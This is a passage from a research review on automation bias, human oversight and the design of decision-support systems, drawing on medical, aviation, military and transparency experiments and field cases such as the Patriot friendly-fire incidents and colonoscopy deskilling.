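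In every study in the table, the doctor enters the final answer. The experiments vary whether the advice is right but keep the level of automation nearly constant, so they can't show whether advice that names an answer does more harm than a display that only marks the evidence. Comparing the marks in one study with the categories in another would not help much, because the images, readers and error rates all differ.

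### How far expertise protects

Many of the older experiments used students, but experiments with radiologists show that experience partly protects against bad advice. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced mammogram readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. In the aneurysm study, false alarms did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable, but judging by its thirty readings, that group seems to have had only three readers.

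Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. The difference is statistically significant, but the tutors' expertise still failed as a safeguard in about two thirds of these cases.

The heart-sound study found no effect of experience, which may be because "expert" is a broad term. A general physician is an expert compared with the public, but the participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts at only 3 out of 5. A person's skill at the exact task on which the software advises her may be what protects her, rather than her profession or her years in it.

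### When the pair beats the better partner

The largest summary of such experiments gives this idea some support. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g*, a difference in standard deviations, was +0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27).

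The relevant comparison depends on why a person is involved in the decision. If the law or medical ethics requires a doctor to decide, the software is useful as long as she decides better with it than without it. If a hospital says that the doctor makes the software safer, her decisions with the software have to be better than those of the software alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose the same two standards for judging oversight. The physicians in their study did not improve on the system alone in the first block, when the system was good, and the system did not improve the physicians' decisions in the later blocks, when it was bad.

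The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

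This is plausible, but it weakens the usual argument for a human decision-maker. As software improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and at those tasks human corrections tend to do harm. On average, then, Bainbridge's objection to having a person supervise a better decision-maker seems to hold.

Similarly, in a randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which describes this trial, also cites later trials with better results, some of which combined the model with training.

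Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published up to June 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argued that the original conclusion was too pessimistic. In the typical study, people judged about thirty cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. Human-AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or AI alone when people received feedback (*g* = +0.12), and slightly worse when they did not (*g* = −0.17). The gain was clearer where the AI also explained its advice.

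Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also often slow or unavailable in real work, and not only in lending. A radiologist may not learn for years that she missed a cancer. For such jobs, experiments without feedback are fairly realistic.

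*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of dividing the work between a person and a model, using 122 questions about which the model was unsure. In one, participants saw the model's two best answers (level 3). In the other, they answered smaller parts of the question and never saw the model's answer. Nothing indicates that the participants were experts, but few other recent studies vary the person's share of the work.

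Compared with working alone, seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* calls this overreliance. That seems too strong, since people who relied too much on wrong answers should have done worse than people working alone, and these people did not. The other method, which hid the model's answer, showed no such pattern, but where the model was right, people using it scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw two answers, and about 8 points lower than those working alone.

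### What the doctors understood

A doctor may follow wrong advice because she never looked at the decisive evidence, because she looked at it but accepted the system's interpretation, or because she saw that the advice was probably wrong and deferred anyway. Only the first two are failures of situation awareness. Her answer is the same in all three cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by scoring accuracy or agreement.

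The word "overreliance" poses the same difficulty. *AI Knows Best?* defines the over-reliance rate as the share of people who gave a wrong answer on questions where the AI was wrong. This includes mistakes people would have made anyway, so even the control group, who saw no AI suggestions, had an over-reliance rate. The rate was higher among people who did see suggestions, and that difference is the evidence that bad advice misled them.

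*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. It excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so experiments with both experts and a good measure of reliance are rare. Even a good measure of reliance describes what people did with the advice rather than what they knew.

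A few studies come closer, including one in which Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes, which gives some evidence about perception. On cancers that the system missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, and fixations lasted an average of 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. These measures fell by about 6% and 4%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Less looking is unlikely to explain the whole drop, unless some readers skipped the tumour altogether, which the averages would not show. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and mistaken it for healthy tissue, much as students in the life-support experiment misjudged readings they had opened.

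The heart-sound study shows deference most clearly, because the judge-first group recorded their own answers first and some of them then changed a right answer to a wrong one. Nobody asked them what they had heard, however. One physician may have replayed the recording and convinced herself that she heard a murmur, which is an error of perception or comprehension. Another may have still been sure that the heart was healthy but decided that a system with 96% accuracy must be right. The questions about the system after the experiment are a rough test of awareness of the AI, but they came too late to show what each physician believed when she changed her answer.

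Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked about beliefs. In their first experiment, 105 physicians treated sixty fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The system automated only analysis, since it recommended no action. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome as soon as they had decided.

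They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0. The average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2.

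The high ratings are close to 70, so some physicians may simply have reported how many treated patients recovered. But treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, so that can't explain the gap of about twenty points between the groups' ratings. The labels had changed the physicians' beliefs about the drug as well as their actions.

By following the labels, physicians also missed some of the evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, a physician left only about three of the thirty "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But this is only part of the explanation, because in the second experiment physicians treated about eleven of the "less sensitive" patients and left nineteen untreated. That was enough to suggest that the drug made little difference, yet they still rated it 47 out of 100.

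The physicians had immediate and accurate feedback on all sixty patients, but most did not use it to correct the labels, which is a caution for Berger and colleagues. They may have needed to know what would have happened to the same patient if they had decided differently, which feedback in medicine rarely shows. Vinas and colleagues also concede that their task was artificial. The physicians had no medical history and no biological reason to doubt the labels, and they may have assumed somebody had already tested the system.

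Most of the other experiments are simplified in a similar way. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised evidence on diagnostic advice from language models comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than unfolding consultations. In a written case, someone has already decided which facts to include, so the doctor does not have to notice the blood in the suction bottle or think to ask about a new medicine. Written cases therefore leave out much of perception, the stage at which most of the pilots' awareness errors began.

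The missing explanation matters for improving a recommender because the remedy depends on why the doctor erred. A doctor who did not look at the evidence needs a display that draws her attention to it, and one who misread it may need an explanation or a second opinion. A doctor who knew better but deferred to the system needs a reason to trust her own judgment, such as a record of how often she has been right when she and the system disagreed.

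## Experiments on transparency, explanations and deciding before seeing the advice

Designers have tried several ways to help users catch wrong advice. One is transparency, which means showing users what the system is doing and what it predicts while they decide. Others are explaining the advice and having users record their own answer before the advice appears. Each change could improve users' situation awareness, help them reject bad advice, or only make them more confident.

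### A model of transparency

The best-known model of transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out three levels of information that an intelligent machine should give its operator. The table applies these levels to the propofol adviser, using invented messages.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
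|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, its goals and the action it proposes | "Lower the rate. Target index: 40 to 60" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | "Index 38 and pressure 85: anaesthesia probably too deep" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Index above 40 within five minutes: 80% likely" |

The three levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what a display shows about the machine rather than what a person knows about the whole situation. Chen and colleagues also don't treat their levels as steps that build on one another. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

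The model predicts that trust will fall if a display reveals that a system is unreliable, so it does not predict that transparency will raise trust in general. Several trials report higher trust ratings as a benefit, but higher trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it.

### Visible errors that people still accept

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested displays of this kind on 131 students, who sent uninhabited vehicles on 200 simulated missions. For each mission, the students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, allowing for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, graphs also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. An attentive student could find the software's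 mistakes in these graphs, because a symbol was missing or a number did not match the map.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that, with the graphs, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the software more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice.

The claim of improved accuracy in the title still holds on the usual measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, which is

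*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of right recommendations a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a person accepts 30% of wrong recommendations with or without the graphs, but the graphs raise her acceptance of right ones from 80% to 90%. Her *d*′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81, although she catches no more errors. A hospital that wants protection against bad advice therefore needs to look at *F* separately.

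About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). They rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when confidence was lower, and the labels brought no net benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses an earlier experiment on aircraft icing, in which McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw an aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias. Some pilots reported rejecting all of the aid's low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy because that advice was right only 25% of the time. A student who rejected all the 60% advice would choose the right vehicle only 40% of the time. A confidence label is most useful when it identifies cases in which the person is likely to do better than the software.

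Reading such displays also takes attention. In a similar vehicle task, *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency made participants' use of advice more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention. The participants were not overworked experts, but the result is a reason for caution about adding three levels of information to a screen in an operating theatre.

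### Controllers, navigators and nuclear crews

Experiments in air traffic control give better evidence that a display can help people catch wrong advice. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) combines two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati, involving 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks in which every recommendation was right, it gave one that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another.

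Half of the participants had an extra display that showed a side view of the aircraft with their altitudes. These participants coped much better than the others with the first wrong recommendation, and slightly better with correct ones. They also answered more SAGAT questions correctly.

The side view showed the airspace, which the ordinary radar display shows only from above, so participants could see where the recommended climb would lead. It did not explain the software's reasoning, but Wickens counts such raw data as a form of transparency and thinks the display worked by raising awareness. That is likely, though confirming it would require checking whether the participants with better answers were the ones who caught the error. The result may also depend on how little the radar display showed about vertical movement, and an extra display of facts participants already had might have helped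 much less.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and task performance but not on workload. The experiment with navigators is weaker evidence about wrong advice than Trapsilawati's, because interpreting a display is a narrower task than deciding whether to overrule the system.

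The nuclear evidence is mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In two of them, displays showed what the plant's small automatic devices were doing, and this transparency improved the crews' performance. These devices included controllers, protective systems and interlocks, which block an action under unsafe conditions. In the third experiment, automation carried out procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not recur.

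A recommender is more like the procedure system than an interlock, so the third result is more relevant. But the experiments also presented information differently, and crews may have gained less in the third because they had to look at dedicated displays as well as the plant, not because procedure automation is harder to make transparent. Skraaning and Jamieson sensibly advise caution rather than giving up on transparency for such systems.

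More information can also do harm. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment in which extra information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They don't think every automatic function should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects a loss of grip without telling the driver how, and there seems little reason for it to tell them.

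### Disagreement among the reviews

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who created the three-level model, write that performance improved consistently across their studies as machines became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues read much of the same evidence and found it "fickle". Performance sometimes did not improve from one level to the next, and the few significant effects on situation awareness were small. Designers had also put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, so comparing levels can't test the model.

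Broader reviews have reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe's dissertation reviews seventeen experiments and finds promising effects of transparency on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covers more research and is more favourable. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and better awareness, and the overall benefits extended to automation failures. It also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation.

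In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi objects that researchers use "transparency" for so many things that they may be comparing "apples to bananas". The larger meta-analysis counts raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm as transparency. Rajabiyazdi therefore pooled only ten experiments that compared displays with and without one added type of information. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi writes that one cannot conclude from the result that transparency improves task performance on average.

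This result doesn't show that transparency fails. An average from ten experiments can easily be uncertain, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked the quality of the studies or analysed their effects on awareness. But a designer still needs evidence about the kind of display she plans to build. The larger meta-analysis can't settle the matter for her, because its average covers displays as different as the controllers' side view and a label that reads "somewhat confident".

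### Explanations look back

Endsley distinguishes transparency from explanation partly by timing. Endsley argues that situation awareness depends on displays that show what is happening now and what is likely to happen next, while explanations of AI mainly cover what has already happened and improve a person's mental model of the system. If an anaesthetist learns after an operation that the adviser had responded only to the brain index and the blood pressure, she may be quicker to suspect it next time, but the explanation comes too late to help her with the patient who was bleeding.

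Transparency and explanation overlap in practice, since many recommenders explain their advice before the person decides. Such an explanation belongs to the second level of the transparency model, and the system's forecast belongs to the third. For the anaesthetist, the important differences are whether the information reaches her in time and whether it concerns the patient or the software.

Recent trials give little reason to expect that explanations given with advice will help people reject it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added explanations in ordinary language to AI advice. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. This difference could be due to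 chance. The published uncertainty range for the rate with explanations is about 32% to 44%, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a moderate loss is possible.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on predictions when a language model explained them, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made participants much slower without improving their decisions.

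A language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, which may be why these explanations did not help. Rajabiyazdi tested more technical explanations with 24 chemical engineering students, who judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from machine learning. The students saw the weight of each input, the rules behind the decision, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. But every listed condition included an explanation, so the trial is better evidence that the three forms work about equally well than that such explanations are useless.

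These trials don't refute Endsley, because they tested whether explanations help with the decision at hand, while her claim is about what people learn for later decisions. A direct test would train one group with explanations and another without, then remove the explanations and compare how well the two groups predict which new cases the software will get wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

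Making people decide first is meant to prevent the anchoring that Endsley describes, because there is no advice yet to confirm or reject. It also gives the anaesthetist her own answer to compare with the recommendation.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways to make people think before they accept an answer. Some of their 199 participants had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with designs that only added explanations. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that chose its software by a satisfaction survey might reject the version that protects patients best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

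Later results are less encouraging for deciding first on its own, and in the heart-sound study physicians who judged first did no better at resisting wrong advice. A simple model shows why the order may not be enough. Suppose there are two possible answers, a person is right with probability *p* on her own, the software is right with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated. If she changes her answer in a share *a* of the cases where the software is right and she is wrong, and in a share *b* of the cases where she is right and it is wrong, her final accuracy is

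*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *a* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If she is right 75% of the time (*p*) and the software is right 90% of the time (*r*), changing her answer at every disagreement gains her 22.5 percentage points of accuracy and loses her 7.5. If the software's accuracy falls to 60%, she gains 15 points and loses 30. Writing her answer down first protects her only if it improves that answer or makes her less willing to abandon it when she is right. If she assumes that every disagreement is her own mistake, her final accuracy will equal the software's, whatever she wrote.

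Deciding first has one practical advantage over the other designs because it leaves a record of doctors' answers before and after they see the advice. Once the true outcomes are known, a hospital can count how often its doctors changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse.

Srivastava and Feigh at Georgia Tech tested whether people judge better if they know the circumstances behind a recommendation. Their 90 participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw only charts of the proposed descent, while others first saw the satellites, dust storms and angle of entry that the plan had to deal with. All of them made a judgment before an AI "mission computer" gave its verdict, and then made the final decision. The experiment therefore can't show what difference the order made.

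Before they knew the computer's verdict, participants who had seen the circumstances mostly agreed with it 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for the others. The computer was always right, so their first judgments were also more accurate. After the verdict, average agreement was about 90% with or without the extra information. Srivastava and Feigh describe the less informed participants as over-reliant because they changed their minds more often, but each change towards the computer's verdict corrected a mistake.

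Learning about the circumstances took participants more effort but left them less frustrated. Having to mark each of the six charts as "good", "bad" or "maybe" increased mental demand and frustration and did not significantly improve their judgement. A compulsory checklist may therefore annoy users without making them more aware.

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* followed up this work with a recommender whose reliability varied. It reports that the extra information raised awareness and performance, reduced overreliance, and that participants could identify the recommender's limits. This evidence is more useful than the first experiment's because people had a reason to disagree with the recommender. It also agrees with the air traffic result, since both studies gave people facts about the situation rather than an argument for the advice.

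### Evidence in place of a recommendation

A more radical change is to have the software stop recommending an option. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option a person is considering and leaves the choice to her. An anaesthetist might name bleeding and too much propofol as possible causes of the falling blood pressure, and the software would list the findings for and against each. She would have no single answer to defer to, but she would still depend on the software's selection of evidence. A system with no data on blood loss could show little evidence of bleeding even when it was the cause.

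In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested part of this idea with the uninhabited-vehicle task. Each of the 142 students completed sixty missions with recommendations and sixty without. Depending on their group, they saw no analysis, the software's scores for each vehicle, or the scores and how the software had calculated them. The software showed scores rather than arguments for and against, but the experiment allowed the same analysis to be compared with and without a recommendation.

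Without a recommendation, the students chose the right vehicle 85% of the time, compared with 89% when they had one. They also took slightly longer and found the system less usable. The analysis improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it, but its benefit did not differ significantly between the two situations (*p* = 0.28), so it would be premature to conclude that people can't use analysis without a recommendation.

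Students with both the analysis and a recommendation scored 91%, better than students without recommendations and better than the recommender alone, which was right on 82.5% of missions. They must therefore have rejected at least 49% of its wrong recommendations, or (91 − 82.5) / 17.5. They got feedback after every mission, while few doctors get feedback after every case.

Gegoff and colleagues had expected students to examine the analysis more carefully when they had no recommendation to follow. Students did judge its accuracy better without a recommendation (94% against 93%), a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Averaged over both kinds of mission, correct decisions took 17.8 seconds with the analysis and 14.2 without it. The fuller display was quicker to use than the one that gave only scores (15.7 seconds against 19.9), so Gegoff and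 colleagues suggest that clear graphics matter more than the amount of information.

Breaking advice into parts doesn't necessarily help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice based on each type of data, and found that people overrode wrong advice less often when they received it in parts, even though separate advice might be expected to expose disagreements and make people more critical.

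### The stage each change acts on

These designs affect different parts of the decision. The controllers' side view and the Mars conditions helped people acquire and analyse information about the task for themselves. Graphs of the software's calculations show the machine's analysis, which a person can study without looking at anything the machine has left out. Confidence labels come after the analysis and mostly change how readily people accept its result.

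If Endsley is right, explanations give a person better knowledge of the system for her next decision. Explanations shown with the advice can also influence which option she selects, but in the 2026 trials that influence did not make people better at rejecting errors.

Deciding before seeing the advice affects the selection stage, although the software stays at level 4. Removing the recommendation lowers the automation of that stage but keeps the software's analysis. The students were less accurate without the recommendation, because the recommender was good and they had enough information to catch many of its mistakes.

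## Accidents, incidents and field studies of systems in use

In an experiment, the researcher plants the wrong recommendations and so knows which they are. In daily use, systems make unplanned mistakes, and their users have had months or years to get used to them. Accident reports and field studies are therefore better than short experiments for detecting complacency and loss of skill, but worse for estimating how common they are.

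### Aircraft accidents

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists 26 accidents and incidents that involved automation, drawn from Federal Aviation Administration material. Twenty-four date from 1972 to 1996, and the most recent is from 2013. In a 2024 commentary, Endsley classed 15 of the 26 (58%) as cases in which the crew were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness.

The count is Endsley's, not Gawron's. Only two of Gawron's entries mention lost situation awareness: a landing short of the runway at East Granby, Connecticut, and a crash near Cali, Colombia, both in 1995. Endsley classified the others herself and doesn't list the cases she counted. She also reports that 36% of the cases involved problems interacting with the automation, but no whole number of cases out of 26 gives that percentage.

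The 58% also can't be generalized to aviation as a whole, because the FAA picked most of these cases as examples of human-factors problems. Other counts in Gawron's report are much lower. In one set of incident reports, lack of awareness of the automation's mode was a factor in only 6%. The FAA team suggested that this was because pilots can hardly report something they were unaware of. An analyst who reads the file afterwards risks overcounting such lapses, because she can see everything the crew missed.

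The table applies the stages of automation and the levels of awareness to five of the cases. The last column is an interpretation of short descriptions, and another reader might fill it in differently.

| Case | What the machine did | Level of automation | Awareness that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1973 | Showed the crew how to fly an approach in fog | Selection, level 4 | Perception: the crew were preoccupied with doubtful guidance and landed short |
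| Near San Francisco, 1985 | Held the aircraft steady after an engine lost power | Execution, full | Perception: the autopilot masked the approaching loss of control |
| Strasbourg, 1992 | Flew the descent the crew had set | Execution, full | Comprehension: they had probably set 3,300 feet per minute instead of a 3.3-degree path |
| Cali, 1995 | Turned back towards a point the aircraft had already passed | Execution, full | Projection: the crew's corrections led towards a mountain |
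| San Francisco, 2013 | Controlled airspeed until a pilot unintentionally switched this off | Execution, full and then none | Perception of the airspeed and comprehension of the mode |

In four of the five cases, the machine was carrying out a decision, so it was more like a pump that delivers a dose than a system that recommends one. The 1985 case is a good example of lost feedback. The autopilot compensated for the failing engine until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive, from which he recovered.

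The Boston crash is closer to decision support because a flight director only shows pilots what to fly. A second incident at Boston, in 1989, shows that such advice can be wrong even when nothing is broken. A captain changed the flight director's mode to get back on course, and in the new mode it indicated a descent of 1,800 feet per minute, more than twice the ordinary approach rate. The aircraft was down to about 500 feet when a ground-proximity warning and a call from the control tower prompted the crew to climb away. The crew had been free to ignore the flight director throughout, but apparently needed information from another source before they did so.

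### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The two friendly aircraft therefore accounted for 18% of the eleven engagements, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

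Patriot automates the acquisition and analysis of information almost completely. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers track an object, classify it and display the result as an icon. The operator sees this result but little of the evidence behind it.

Britain's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew then had about a minute to decide whether to fire. This was level 5 on the ten-level scale, since the machine needed their approval. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too. The crew failed mainly in comprehension, because they accepted the computer's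 interpretation, but they also lacked facts that might have made them doubt it. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The second shooting involved a higher level of automation. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a crew who saw what looked like a ballistic missile and readied their launchers as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The crew had misidentified the target and had also wrongly believed that they would still decide whether to fire.

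The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance. Its report is classified, but SpaceNews describes a public summary that criticised the system's autonomy, its poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine its data with data from other sensors. The panel wanted operators to play a greater role in choosing targets. That would have helped the second crew more than the first, who already had the final decision but lacked the knowledge to make it well.

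According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for twelve years trained the officers in charge mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". Automation was at most part of the cause, since skills also fade without training.

The 18% rate also depends on what one counts. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so batteries must have tracked friendly aircraft a great many times without firing. With that many opportunities, even a very rare error can produce two shootings. A test with a few hundred friendly aircraft could therefore easily have missed the problem, although this doesn't make the rate acceptable.

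### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI chatbot's error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

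Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest, and that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report. Aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

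The only check anyone has described came after the report had circulated and the aircraft were in the air. CNN's account doesn't identify the officials or establish whether anyone compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest earlier. It rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No official account has confirmed or corrected the story. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, whether the chatbot was a commercial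 product or a government system.

The chatbot automated the analysis of information and supplied a single answer, which is roughly level 4. Nothing suggests that it recommended boarding the ship. The analyst had the material but accepted a wrong account of what it meant, so the failure was probably one of comprehension. The people who read the report received only a conclusion in a familiar format, and may not have known that a chatbot had produced it. If so, they lacked even the first of Endsley's three kinds of awareness of the AI system, which is perception.

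Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the case would appear to be a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but confirming this requires knowing what the analyst checked, which nobody has published. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who points out that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources before AI existed. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data come from, and the case fits her description well. It also shows that having people in the approval chain helps only if one of them checks the original evidence, since several people presumably approved the operation based on the same report.

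### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the live video. They automate the acquisition and analysis of information, but the doctor still decides what each growth is and whether to remove it.

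In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Nineteen experienced doctors did the examinations, and after the introduction the date of each examination determined whether they had the AI. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

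| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less attentive when they work without it.

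The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The doctors were clearly busier, as the total number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and a hurried doctor finds fewer adenomas. The third row of the table gives this explanation some support, because detection with AI was also lower than it had been without AI before the introduction, although that difference could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.17). If the doctors had only become dependent on the system, one might expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before, but the AI may have made up for only part of what they had lost.

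Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems more likely. A doctor who has learned to expect a mark on the screen may search less actively when the system is off. In Endsley's terms this would be a failure of perception, but the study recorded what doctors found, not where they looked. The distinction matters to hospitals because a habit of attention might recover within days without the system, while a lost skill would need retraining. To separate the effect of AI from that of workload, researchers could have centres adopt the system at randomly chosen dates and compare them month by month.

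Even on the most worrying reading, the result applies only when the AI is unavailable. It doesn't show how often doctors miss an adenoma that the AI fails to mark, which is the more frequent danger while the system is running.

### Override rates in clinics and child protection

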